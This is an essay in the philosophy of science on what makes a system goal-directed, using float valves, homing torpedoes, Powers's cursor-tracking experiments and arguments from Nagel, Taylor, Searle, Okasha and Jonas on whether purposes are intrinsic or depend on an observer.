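In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel defines directive organisation for a system that has some property G, where having G depends on several variables. Suppose one variable changes by enough to destroy G if the others stayed the same. The system is directively organised with respect to G if, over a whole range of such changes, the other variables change in a way that preserves or restores G. Nagel also required the variables to be independent, so that the value of one does not fix the value of another at the same moment. This requirement can exclude the ball even when the bowl moves.

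A float valve in a toilet cistern meets these conditions. Here G is the state in which the cistern is full. When water leaks out, the level drops, the float sinks, and an arm opens the inlet valve until the cistern is full again. The laws of nature allow any combination of valve opening and water level, and only the arm links the two.

In the bowl, by contrast, the compensating variable would have to be the inward force on the ball, but by the laws of mechanics the ball's position determines that force. Force and position can't vary independently, so on Nagel's definition the ball is not compensating for anything. The same is true of the magnetic torpedo, because its position relative to the ship determines the pull.

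Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel returned to independence in those lectures and treated it as a serious problem. Nagel took independence to mean that no known law of nature connects the variables determinately. This makes independence relative to what scientists know at a given time, which he accepted as an honest admission of a common state of science. The relativity is a serious drawback, because a system could then stop being goal-directed when a physicist discovered a new law, even though the system itself had not changed.

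Nagel had seen the danger by 1961. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he recalled that people before Newton regarded the fall of bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed because they believed things had natural places. People reclassified both when physics improved. Nagel concluded that it was at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an identifiable objective basis. He also pointed out that one can correctly state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles on which some quantity takes an extreme value. For instance, the ball comes to rest where its potential energy is lowest.

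Nagel's independence requirement is also hard to apply to the float valve. Once you know the length of the arm, geometry fixes the valve opening from the water level, just as mechanics fixes the force on the ball once you know the shape of the bowl. Nagel needs a reason to treat the arm as removable and the bowl as given. The best one is probably that you can unscrew the arm and still have a water level, a valve and a water supply, which you could then connect differently or work by hand. If you flatten the bowl, no inward force remains to connect to anything. Understood this way, Nagel's requirement no longer depends on which laws anyone knows. It also comes close to Jonas's distinction, since both depend on whether somebody could cut or reverse the link between error and correction.

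### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that nobody had examined the concept of feedback with the care it deserved, so saying that the float valve has feedback and the ball does not may not be enough to distinguish them. Taylor and the philosopher Israel Scheffler had attacked the behaviourist assumptions of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological", but they and the people they criticised largely took "feedback" for granted, on more or less intuitive grounds.

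The ball shows why intuition is not enough to tell goal-seeking from settling down. Its position affects the force on it, the force affects its speed, and the speed changes its position. An engineer could draw this as a closed loop that looks just like a diagram of the governor. If any loop that shrinks a deviation counts as negative feedback, then the ball and the cooling coffee both have it.

A narrower meaning requires an error signal that is distinct from the error. The float valve has one, because the position of the float represents the water level and can represent it wrongly. A float that has taken in water sits too low, so the valve stays open too long and the cistern overfills. The ball can't have this kind of fault, because nothing in the bowl separately registers the ball's distance from the bottom.

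Rosenblueth and colleagues could adopt the narrower meaning, and the phrase "controlled by the error" suggests that they had something like it in mind. But they would have to experiment as well as watch. They could play a recording of a ship through a small underwater loudspeaker. A steered torpedo would turn towards it, even though the sound would be too weak to push or pull the torpedo any noticeable distance. That experiment respects their rule of studying only inputs and outputs, but it depends on comparing the input's energy with the output's, and the equation of the loop leaves out that comparison.

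### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the same six cases. The "separate power" column uses Jonas's distinction between a signal and the energy it directs.

| Case and outcome | Braithwaite | Sommerhoff | Nagel | Separate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, resting at the bottom | passes | passes only if the bowl moves | fails | fails |
| Planet, keeping its orbit | fails | fails | fails | fails |
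| Magnetic torpedo, touching the ship | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Float valve, full cistern | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Steered torpedo, touching the ship | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Snake, catching a frog | passes | passes | fails once the strike has begun | passes |

The planet fails every test because nothing restores its orbit. If the Earth sped up by 1%, its year would become about 11 days longer permanently. But this verdict depends on the outcome chosen in the first column. If the outcome were only that the Earth is still going round the sun next year, many different starting speeds would lead to it, and the Earth would pass Braithwaite's test.

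Nagel's test gives the most believable verdicts on the ball and the magnetic torpedo, but not on the snake. His reason for insisting on persistence appears in his reply to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directed processes by the programs that control them, such as the one in an organism's genes. As Suppes relates, Nagel replied that a program is not sufficient, because one also controls the knee-jerk reflex, which lacks persistence. That seems right about the knee, which jerks when a doctor taps it whether or not there is anything to kick. But a single strike by a snake also lacks persistence, even though the snake aims it.

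Sommerhoff's definition explains what is special about the aimed strike, but it also counts the magnetic torpedo as goal-seeking. Adding a requirement of separate power would exclude the torpedo and the ball in the moving bowl while keeping the snake. The combined definition doesn't refer to feedback, yet it sorts all six cases plausibly, unless you think it absurd to say that a float valve seeks anything.

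### Guidance from a larger structure

McShea and Babcock accept plasticity and persistence as the marks of goal-directed behaviour and ask what makes them possible. Their answer is a field, meaning a large structure that surrounds and guides a smaller thing. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound spreading from the ship. Because the sound is present all along the route, it can redirect the torpedo whenever the torpedo strays, which accounts for persistence. The torpedo can also start from anywhere within the sound, which accounts for plasticity.

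McShea and Babcock apply the idea to living things as well. In a young fruit fly embryo, the cells produce molecules whose concentration changes gradually from one end to the other, and this gradient guides the division of the body into segments. The genes inside a single cell could not do this alone, because they contain no information about where the cell is in the embryo. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile at night uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. They bet that all goal-directed systems have this nested structure, and that explanations at a single level, such as chemistry, will therefore never replace talk of goals.

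The account is right that guidance has to come from outside, since nothing in a torpedo's rudder mechanism contains the position of the ship. But the Milky Way would guide a beetle back to the dung pile just as well as away from it, and a torpedo with crossed wires would use the same sound to steer away from the ship. The field lets the beetle or the torpedo correct its course, but doesn't determine which course it corrects towards. The account also has trouble with the engine governor, since the linkage that sets the proper speed is part of the engine and does not surround it.

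The field account also seems to count the ball in the bowl as goal-seeking again. The bowl is larger than the ball, surrounds it, and directs it back to the bottom from wherever it is displaced. A magnet's field also literally surrounds a magnetic torpedo. The account loses Jonas's distinction because McShea and Babcock ask where the guidance comes from, not what supplies the power.

They may not mind this, because they also reject the assumption that teleology is all or nothing, present in organisms and absent from non-living things. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the ball can have a little of it, the float valve more and the falcon a great deal, and nobody has to say where it begins. This fits the table rather well, since the tests disagree most about the cases in the middle. It does require some account of what varies by degree. The range of disturbances that a thing recovers from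 is an obvious candidate, but it can't be the whole answer. By that measure, a ball in a deep bowl, which comes back from every push that doesn't carry it over the rim, could rank above a steered torpedo, which loses its target if the ship stops its engines.

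## Does the goal depend on who describes the system?

A torpedo follows a ship round a bend, hits it and explodes. Most people would say its goal was to hit the ship. But the run also ended in a loud noise, a cloud of bubbles and a nearly empty fuel tank. Somebody has to pick one of these results as the goal before there is any error to measure, as Rosenblueth and colleagues defined error.

People who object that goals depend on the observer may mean that we find out about goals by observing, that an observer selects one of a process's many results to count as the goal, or that there is no goal apart from an observer. Each claim is much stronger than the one before, and people often use arguments for the weaker ones as if they supported the stronger ones.

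We learn about other people's goals by observing them, though Taylor noted that an agent doesn't have to watch his own behaviour to learn what he is trying to do. The need for observation doesn't show whether goals depend on us. Doctors use thermometers to detect fevers, but people have fevers whether or not anyone takes their temperature. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates what makes a process goal-directed from how we can tell that it is. He uses the distinction against Nagel, who had objected to Mayr's account partly because nobody can see the program that supposedly controls an organism's behaviour. Okasha replies that a hidden program could still be what makes the behaviour goal-directed, even if people have to judge by other signs.

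### Taylor's objection and the reply

In 1950 Taylor argued that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that the torpedo aims at the ship, not at the bubbles, perhaps because we know what navies want. Taylor also imagined a ship pulling in a torpedo by a rope attached to the torpedo's nose. This torpedo reaches the ship too, and the rope corrects any sideways drift, so he thought it would count as teleological under the 1943 definition.

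Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. This is a good question for anyone who thinks that only living things can have purposes, because if swerving after the man is evidence of purpose when a human drives, it is also evidence when the controls are mechanical.

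But the example does not resolve Taylor's difficulty, because it starts with the purpose already settled. Suppose you watch the car approach the man for five seconds. The driver may want to run him down, frighten him, or pull up beside him and ask the way. Any of these aims could produce the same five seconds of driving, and replacing the driver with a machine doesn't help you choose between them.

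Taylor returned to the problem in a rejoinder, citing the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one can plausibly select any state that actually results from such a process as its end. Taylor also offered his own account of purpose, which used "belief" and "desire" in a broad sense. On this usage, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On an account like this, the driver's desire settles what the goal is, whatever an onlooker thinks. The account doesn't settle the goal of a driverless car unless something in the controls functions as a desire.

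Rosenblueth and Wiener could have given a better answer, that an observer can identify the driver's goal by changing the conditions and watching again. If the man stops walking, a driver who wants directions will brake. If the man climbs over a wall, a driver who wants to kill him may look for a gap. Mace's point is strong when the observer sees only one run, but much weaker when the observer can run such tests.

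### The error that disappears from the equation

A line of algebra seems to show that even the error depends on the description. Multiply out the loop from the first section, x(n+1) = x(n) + k(g − x(n)), and you get

x(n+1) = (1 − k)x(n) + kg

With k = 0.5 and g = 20, this becomes x(n+1) = 0.5x(n) + 10. The values are the same as before, but the formula no longer contains the number 20 or any subtraction of the present value from a goal. Two engineers could therefore agree on every reading while one says that the device corrects half its error at every step and the other says that it halves its value and adds 10.

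The second engineer can still recover the 20 by finding the value that the formula leaves unchanged. The only solution of x = 0.5x + 10 is 20. She can describe the device without using the word "error", but it will still settle at 20.

Interference makes the goal harder to identify from the rewritten formula. With the earlier leak of 1 unit per step, the formula becomes x(n+1) = 0.5x(n) + 9, and the device settles at 18. A device with a reference value of 18 and no leak obeys the same formula, because half of 18 is 9. So one engineer can say that the device aims at 20 and falls short, while the other says that it aims at 18 and reaches it. Nobody can tell who is right by watching the value. But if someone finds and plugs a leak, the value climbs to 20, which shows that the second engineer was wrong.

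She could reply that the leak was part of the device, so the device aimed at 18 until somebody altered it. The description does matter here, because the reference value depends on where you draw the edge of the system. But two people who draw the edge in the same place will get the same answer.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), the control theorist William Powers turned this kind of interference into a method. You guess which variable a system might be controlling and work out how much a disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing to stop it. Then you disturb the variable. If it moves about as much as you predicted, the guess was wrong, and you try another. If it hardly moves, you look for the action that cancelled the disturbance. Finally, you check that the system senses the variable, because it should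 lose control of the variable when you block that sensing.

Powers demonstrated the method on people. A practised person sat in front of a screen and held a handle that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position by adding two numbers:

cursor = handle + disturbance

The disturbance was a smoothly varying random number, which people could detect only through its effect on the cursor. Each run began with the disturbance off, so that Powers could measure where the person kept the cursor without it. The computer then applied the disturbance for about a minute. Powers first used regular waves. After a critic suggested that people were memorising them, Powers switched to a random-number routine that would take 37,000 hours to repeat.

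In the first experiment, people tried to keep the cursor level with the centre row of dots. It typically strayed by about 2% of full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second, people chose some other height and held the cursor there just as well. In the third, they moved the cursor in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm and the handle started to move irregularly. A goal can therefore be a changing pattern, although Powers judged the match in this experiment by eye and said serious work would need a better measure.

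The handle's position usually had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance, which nobody could see, but below 0.1 with the visible cursor. This is surprising if you expect people to respond to what they see. They kept the cursor so nearly still that its small remaining movements were almost unrelated to what their hands were doing. Someone who looked for the goal by asking which visible thing best predicted the behaviour would therefore have rejected the cursor, even though people were trying to control its position.

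The fourth experiment changed the connection between handle and cursor so that the same push had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. The cursor still strayed by only about 2%, and most people noticed nothing new, but the relation between disturbance and handle changed to match the new connection. Anyone who studies purpose by relating inputs to outputs, as the 1943 paper recommended, may therefore obtain a curve that describes the equipment between the hand and the screen and reveals very little about the person.

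The fifth experiment bears most directly on Taylor's objection. Four cursors appeared side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle pushed cursors 1 and 3 one way and cursors 2 and 4 the other way. Each person picked one cursor and held it steady. Since each person saw all four cursors and moved all four with the handle, an observer could not identify the goal from what the person saw or moved.

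Powers measured control with a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Variance measures how widely a quantity varies, and its square root is the standard deviation. The expected variance is the variance the cursor would have if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, which is the sum of their variances. For example, if the handle and the disturbance each have a standard deviation of 10 units, the cursor's should be about 14. If the cursor's actual standard deviation is 2, S is about −6. An uncontrolled cursor should have an S of about 0.

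Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to 0 on ten-minute runs. When the experimenter covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it. Covering the other three made no difference. The ball in the bowl fails this last step because it has no senses to block.

In the sixth experiment, people had to hold some other aspect of the same display constant. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. They could, for example, keep cursors 1 and 4 level with each other while both wandered up and down, because the handle moves those two in opposite directions. They couldn't do this with cursors 1 and 3, which the handle moves together. Other people kept three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted 16 such possibilities, but a person with a single handle could control only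 one at a time.

These experiments are a good reply to the claim that the observer selects the goal. The experimenter chooses which variables to test, but if she is interested in cursor 2 while the person is controlling cursor 3, cursor 2 will still score about 0. Powers also explained how observers read their own purposes into a system. In standard tracking studies, experimenters called the cursor's distance from a mark the "error", although the person might be keeping it off the mark deliberately. For example, a pilot who wants to descend keeps the artificial horizon above its centre mark, and an experimenter who assumes he wants to fly level will wrongly record this as an error.

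The evidence has limits. Powers described the experiments only in general terms and called them demonstrations of principle. His subjects were practised and he had asked them to control something, so he mostly knew in advance that there was a goal to find. If a person changed goals every few seconds, the goals would be much harder to identify, because S varies widely on short runs.

### What the test finds in a torpedo

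Suppose an engineer tests a torpedo that uses two microphones to steer by sound. The table shows the results we would expect for each of four possible goals.

| Candidate goal | Disturbance | What the torpedo does |
|---|---|---|
| Using up its fuel | Add fuel | Steers as before and does not burn it faster |
| Exploding | Remove the detonator | Steers as before and finds no other way to explode |
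| Hitting the ship | Play a louder recording of a ship to one side | Turns towards the loudspeaker and misses the ship |
| Keeping the sound straight ahead | Move the source of the sound | Turns until the sound is straight ahead again |

The test rules out the spent fuel and the explosion as goals without relying on what the navy wanted, but it also rules out hitting the ship. The torpedo follows a turning ship only because the sound comes from the ship. It protects the direction of the sound against every disturbance in the table.

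Powers would have expected this. He held that control systems control what they sense, and that effects they don't sense matter only to a user or an onlooker. On this view, sinking the ship is a side effect, even though it is the reason people built the torpedo. That makes the goal independent of the observer, but the goal that the test finds concerns the torpedo's own microphones, whereas the 1943 definition required a goal that concerns another object. The claim that the ship was the torpedo's goal therefore needs a further reason.

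### Variables that always move together

Powers could identify the controlled cursor because the four disturbances were independent. Suppose cursors 1 and 3 had the same disturbance. The handle moves them the same way, so holding one steady would hold the other steady too, and both would have the same S. The cardboard might distinguish them if covering cursor 1 ruined the person's control and covering cursor 3 did not. But a sensible person would look at whichever cursor was still visible, and neither test would show which one they had been using before.

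The same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. According to Wright, this also keeps their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. An observer who only watches the lake can't tell which of the two the plankton are controlling. Experiments with artificial lights can separate them, and Wright concluded that the goal is constant light and the benefit is constant oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else, such as avoiding predators. He and Wright can disagree about the benefit and still accept the same result about the light.

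Some pairs of goal descriptions can't be distinguished by any experiment, but not all of these are worrying. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps it at 68°F, and these are two names for one goal. The hard cases are pairs of different goals that call for the same behavior throughout the system's life. You could set up a situation where they call for different behavior, as with the lamps, but the system might then do something it had never done before, and you would have to decide whether this revealed its old goal or gave it a new one.

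Okasha concludes from such problems that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal. He allows that considering what a system would do in other circumstances may help, but he thinks it better to look for the goal inside the system. His conclusion seems too pessimistic for Powers's cursors, where the test quickly cut many candidates down to one, but it seems right for a creature that has only ever lived in one lake, if nobody has a lamp to test it with.

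### Searle and Dennett

John Searle made a stronger claim in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), that all functions are observer-relative rather than intrinsic. An object's mass is intrinsic to it, but the object is a screwdriver only in relation to people who make or use it as one. Searle argued that the same applies to the heart. It pumps blood as a matter of fact, but when we call pumping its function, we add that we value survival. If we most valued praising God with thumping noises, he argued, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

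Searle's argument is convincing about "better", but it doesn't carry over easily to goals in the sense of controlled variables. When you stand up, your blood pressure starts to fall and your heart beats faster to keep it up. The pressure stays nearly the same while the thumping changes. By Powers's test, your body is controlling the pressure and not the thumping, and this would still be true in a society that valued the thumping more.

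Observer-relative features aren't up to each observer. Searle stressed that it can be an objective fact that something is a screwdriver, or that a piece of paper is money. Describing a banknote as a bookmark doesn't change what it is. So even if a torpedo's goal did depend on people, it could depend on those who built and launched it rather than on whoever describes it.

Daniel Dennett took a different approach. His "intentional stance" means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever serves its desires. Okasha reports Dennett's view that there is no sharp line between really having such states and merely behaving as if one did, so the question is whether the stance is useful. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that the patterns visible from the stance are real, which suggests that the goal is not simply up to the observer. Roughly,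 a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item.

In Powers's first experiment, a one-minute run at 60 readings a second produces 3,600 positions of the handle, which look random on their own. But anyone who has the record of the disturbance and knows that the person is holding the cursor at the centre can reconstruct all 3,600 to within about 2%. Observers can describe the run without mentioning the goal, but they then have to write down a much longer list, whatever their preference.

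Dennett's criterion is more permissive than Powers's test, though. He accepted that two observers might find different imperfect patterns in the same behaviour, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. His criterion would also count a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl as showing a real pattern, since "it ends up at the bottom" is a very short description. Pointing out that a pattern is real is therefore a good reply to the claim that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a purpose.

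### The observer in second-order cybernetics

Some cyberneticians accepted that goals depend on an observer and made this part of their theory. In *Ethics and Second order Cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster argued that a complete theory of the brain has to account for the writing of that theory, and that a cybernetician who enters his own field likewise has to account for his own activity. He called the result second-order cybernetics, which studies observers along with the systems they observe.

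The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana summed up this approach in 1970: "anything said is said by an observer". In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), he and Francisco Varela argued that a living system is a machine that continually produces its own parts, and that one can explain how it works without mentioning purposes. In their view, purposes belong to the description given by an observer, who sees the organism and its surroundings together and relates one to the other.

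The motto is true, but it applies equally to the statement that the Moon is lighter than the Earth, and the Moon's mass doesn't depend on astronomers. Maturana and Varela's more specific argument is better because it gives a reason for treating purpose differently from mass, but the reason is weaker than they needed. You can explain how each part of a thermostat works without mentioning the temperature at which it keeps the room. The thermostat still keeps the room at that temperature, so leaving the temperature out of the explanation doesn't show that the goal depends on who is explaining.

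*Second Order Cybernetics* (2024) compares the two orders of cybernetics to the physics of Newton and of Einstein. First-order cybernetics is still good enough for many control problems, just as Newton's physics is still good enough for flights to the Moon. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't support the view that goals are up to observers. In physics, observers who move relative to each other measure different speeds for the same train, but each can calculate what the other will measure. If goals were relative to observers in that way, a rule would convert one observer's goal into another's. The engineers who disagreed about the leak have such a rule, since they can say exactly how the reference value changes when they move the edge of the device, but observers who simply have different interests don't.

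Richards and von Glasersfeld (1979) read Powers's own theory this way. *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* connects his model of layered feedback loops with constructivism, the view that people build their knowledge of the world rather than simply receive it. The experimenter is also a control system and has only her own perceptions to go on. This may well be right about knowledge, but she does not choose her results. She can test cursor 2 and get an S of 0 when she hoped for a different value.

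### Fact, bias or heuristic in biology

Biologists attribute goals to things that nobody designed, so they can't settle disagreements about those goals by appealing to an engineer's intentions. Okasha asks whether these attributions are factual, reflect a human bias or serve as a useful heuristic, and he gives different answers for different parts of biology.

Okasha is most sceptical about the broad category that Nagel and Mayr tried to define. It includes a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon returning to its stream, a body regulating its temperature and a person writing an article. He points out that understanding one of these processes tells us nothing about how the others work. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from a young age, to see purpose where there is none. So perhaps the only thing these processes share is that they remind us of someone pursuing a goal. Okasha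 thinks the category could still turn out to be objective if, in every member, an inner representation of the goal helped to produce the process.

This argument only gives us reason to doubt that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class that exists in nature independently of our sorting. A class can have definite members even if they are a mixed group. Things that weigh more than 3 kilograms have little in common, yet you can weigh a melon to find out whether it is one of them. Similarly, the plankton may be controlling the light even if "goal-directed" is a poor category for biology as a whole. The bias is a good reason to test our impressions, but it doesn't prove that they are all wrong.

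Okasha thinks that some animals probably do act on a mental representation of a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for this. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and is then conditioned to find the reward less attractive. If it presses less, the reward was a goal, and if it keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also required the animal to be sensitive to the connection between its action and the result, and he argued that rats meet both requirements. Okasha finds the second requirement too strict, but the test has the same merit as Powers's, because the animal's behaviour can contradict the observer's assumption.

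Sometimes it does. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, and they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether horizontal lines are in view, although they seem to scan the ground and plan a route. Okasha concludes that describing the spider in terms of beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would get in the way of understanding it. The experiments refuted the idea that the spiders plan a route, but they didn't show that reaching the prey was just one result among many that an onlooker had picked out.

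Okasha is most favourable to goal talk as a heuristic in evolutionary biology, where people write as if an organism were trying to survive and reproduce. He argues that this works because an organism's traits normally serve a single overall end. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is an exception. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treats the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival will not understand what it is doing.

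Even a heuristic use of "goal" can therefore be wrong, which would be impossible if goals were whatever observers said they were. The claim that there is no goal apart from an observer is false, at least if a goal is a condition that a system senses and defends against disturbance. It is still partly true that the observer selects the goal, because somebody has to decide whether to study the ant or the fluke, whether a leak belongs to the device, and which variables to test. If two variables always vary together, somebody may also have to decide which one to call the goal. Within those choices, the system's behaviour rules out most candidates, including some that nearly everyone would have chosen, such as the ship as the torpedo's goal.

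## Serving a purpose and having one

An engineer can use Powers's test to find out which variable a torpedo keeps steady despite disturbances, without being told what the torpedo is for. But this doesn't show that the torpedo has a purpose of its own, because an object can serve a purpose without having one, as a bread knife does.

A knife's purpose is extrinsic, because it comes from whoever made or uses the knife. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the system itself. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces this contrast to Aristotle and Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that organisms and artefacts share an intricate order that we associate with skilled design, but that only organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce. He held that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. The wheels of a watch also depend on one another, but they don't make or repair one another.

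Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but they meant only that seeking a target is part of how it works. A torpedo can have an intrinsic purpose in this sense and still be steering itself for somebody else's purposes. Nahas argues that the ambiguity about intrinsic purpose in cybernetics came from behaviourists who, like Tolman, had kept the concept of purpose.

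### The car and the weapon

Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a car pursuing a man along a road can be read as an argument for not asking whose purpose the pursuit is. Anyone who judges purpose by behaviour should say the same about the car whether it has a driver or mechanical controls. The man has a practical reason to agree, because he has to predict the car's movements in the same way in both cases, expecting it to swerve left if he dodges left.

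The weak point is the first car, where the purpose belongs to the driver. If he kills the man, a court will try him, not the car. A car steered by radio from a hill 300 metres away would swerve after the man exactly as the others do, but the person who wants to run him down would be on the hill. The behaviour on the road therefore doesn't show where the purpose is.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could deal with part of this by experiment. If you jam the radio, the car steered from the hill stops following the man, but the other two don't. So the control is inside the automatic car, as it is inside the car with a driver. The experiment can't show whether the controls have a purpose or merely carry out the wishes of whoever installed them.

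Their other example, as Tugby reports it, is a weapon that could be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Suppose an engineer builds a missile to chase the hot exhausts of tanks, and in use it turns towards a baker's oven. If someone moves the oven, the missile changes course to follow it, so it is seeking heat even though its designer meant it to hit tanks.

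System-property theorists, according to Tugby, therefore hold that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a particular goal. The weapon shows why they are not sufficient. They are not necessary because a system with the right organisation could come about by accident. A landslide might wedge a log against a sluice gate so that the log floats up and opens the gate whenever the pond rises. The pond would then have a regulator that nobody designed. Tugby's further reason for leaving the designer out is that intentions are themselves purposive, so if we used them to explain a machine's goals, we would still have to explain the intentions.

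The weapon is a good counterexample to the view that a machine's goal is just its maker's aim, but it doesn't show that the machine has a purpose in the way its maker has one. A goal can depart from the designer's aim without becoming the machine's own or anyone else's. For example, a thermostat with a bent sensor might hold a house at 30°C when the dial is set to 20. If someone opens a window, it brings the house back to 30, just as a working thermostat would bring it back to 20. The owner calls it broken and has it repaired, and nobody thinks the thermostat has been thwarted.

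### Jonas's pilot

Jonas put the difference between serving a purpose and having one at the centre of his critique of cybernetics. His argument about the torpedo goes as follows:

1. No part of a homing torpedo has the purpose of hitting the ship.
2. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, he has that purpose, but he could leave and take it with him.
3. Replacing him with a device that has no purpose cannot spread his purpose over the torpedo as a whole.
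4. The device therefore carries out only the purpose of the commander who sent the torpedo.

The claim about the parts is hard to dispute. The microphones respond to sound and the rudder turns, and neither by itself has anything to do with ships. The claim about the pilot is also true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because his leaving removes the steering as well as the purpose, and the torpedo runs on unguided. Someone who thinks purpose consists in control would expect this, and would also expect the purpose to return if a device took over the steering.

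Jonas needs the claim about replacement to rule that out, and the obvious reply is that an organisation can have properties its parts lack. Suppose a man taps on a table once a second, and you replace him with a pendulum clock. No part of the clock could tick steadily all day by itself. The pendulum alone would swing less and less, and the weight alone would drop to the floor, but together they tick once a second. After the replacement, the arrangement as a whole does the ticking that one member did before.

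The reply also applies to the pilot. None of his nerve cells has the purpose of hitting a ship. If a whole could never have a purpose that all its parts lacked, he wouldn't have one either, so he would have none to take away.

A more careful version of Jonas's claim is that the torpedo as a whole had no purpose while the pilot was aboard, and that replacing him with something without a purpose gives us no reason to think the torpedo has gained one. Similarly, a car doesn't start speaking French when an automatic steering system replaces its French-speaking driver. But the steering system isn't designed to speak, whereas the torpedo's device does do the pilot's steering, which is what matters under the feedback definition. Whether restoring the steering also restores the purpose depends on what a purpose is, and neither side can settle this by describing the replacement again.

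The conclusion that the device carries only the commander's purpose also goes too far. A conscript pilot serves his commander's purpose, perhaps out of fear of being shot, but he is really trying to hit the ship. Serving someone else's purpose doesn't prevent you from having your own, so the torpedo may have a goal of its own even though it serves the navy.

### Goals that can be stated

Unlike the device, the pilot can say what he is trying to do. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask used this difference in his 1969 paper *The meaning of cybernetics in the behavioural sciences*, which proposed extending the meaning of "goal". Pask called a system "taciturn" if an observer has to assert or discover its goal, as with a torpedo. He contrasted such systems with "language-oriented" ones, which people can ask or instruct to adopt a goal and which can describe their own goals in return.

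Pask's extension supplements feedback with a way for a goal to pass from one person to another. Feedback is still needed, since someone who agrees to carry a full cup across a room has to correct each tilt on the way. But the extension casts doubt on the idea that a purpose must start inside you to be yours. If you ask a friend to open the window and she agrees, opening it is now her purpose too, even though the idea was yours.

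However, being able to state a goal isn't enough to have one. A thermostat with a small screen can display "20°C", but the screen gives it no more of a purpose than it had before. Nor is stating a goal necessary, if a falcon can try to catch its prey. In the friend's case, it seems to matter that she could have refused, for example if she had been cold or had just painted the frame. To do that, she needs other goals to weigh the request against, and adding a screen to a thermostat doesn't give it any.

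### Jonas on need

Jonas's own answer was that living things act from need. An organism has to keep replacing the material it is made of, and if it stops, it ceases to exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running. You could leave a torpedo in a store for ten years and then fire it, but a mouse in the same store would die within days without food. Finding food therefore makes a difference to the mouse itself, whereas the torpedo has no need to hit the ship and is destroyed when it does.

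This is a much better argument than the one about the pilot, because it rests on something that neither the torpedo nor any of its parts has. It also supplements feedback rather than replacing it, since the mouse still has to find its way to the food and probably uses feedback to do so. Need is supposed to explain why getting there is the mouse's own purpose.

The contrast between organisms and machines isn't as sharp as Jonas suggested. Embryologists can freeze a human embryo in liquid nitrogen, which stops its metabolism, and it may develop normally years later. Jonas could plausibly reply that a frozen embryo has no purposes until it thaws. A candle flame is a harder case for him, because it too exists only as long as it takes in new material, and it goes out if you cover it with a glass. If needing something to go on existing were enough for having a purpose, the flame would have the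 purpose of getting oxygen.

Jonas could exclude the flame because he thought that an animal's need shows itself as appetite and fear. But this changes the question from whether something has a goal to whether it feels anything about that goal, and one can be true without the other. When you are asleep, your breathing deepens if the carbon dioxide in your blood rises, so your body is controlling the level even though you feel nothing. A football fan watching a penalty on television may feel a great deal about whether it goes in but has no control over it.

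The argument from need doesn't require feelings. *Naturalized Teleology* argues for separating the two, and favours an account of purpose based on biological organisation rather than phenomenology. That seems the right way to develop Jonas's idea, since it lets us ask whether a bacterium has purposes without first deciding whether it has experiences. But anyone who accepts this account needs another reason to deny that the flame has purposes.

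### Accounts based on self-maintenance

A system maintains itself if its own activity helps to produce the conditions it depends on. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use this idea to explain how a system can do something well or badly by its own standards. They offer it as an alternative to theories that base the standards on evolutionary history. Rocks, tables and cars don't maintain themselves, but whirlpools do, in a simple way. Living things go further because they make their own parts and their own boundary, such as a membrane.

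According to Barandiaran and Rama, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on this to maintain themselves, and the heart depends on them in turn. This mutual dependence also determines how fast each part should work. If you haven't taken a breath for two minutes, you need to breathe faster, whatever anyone else thinks.

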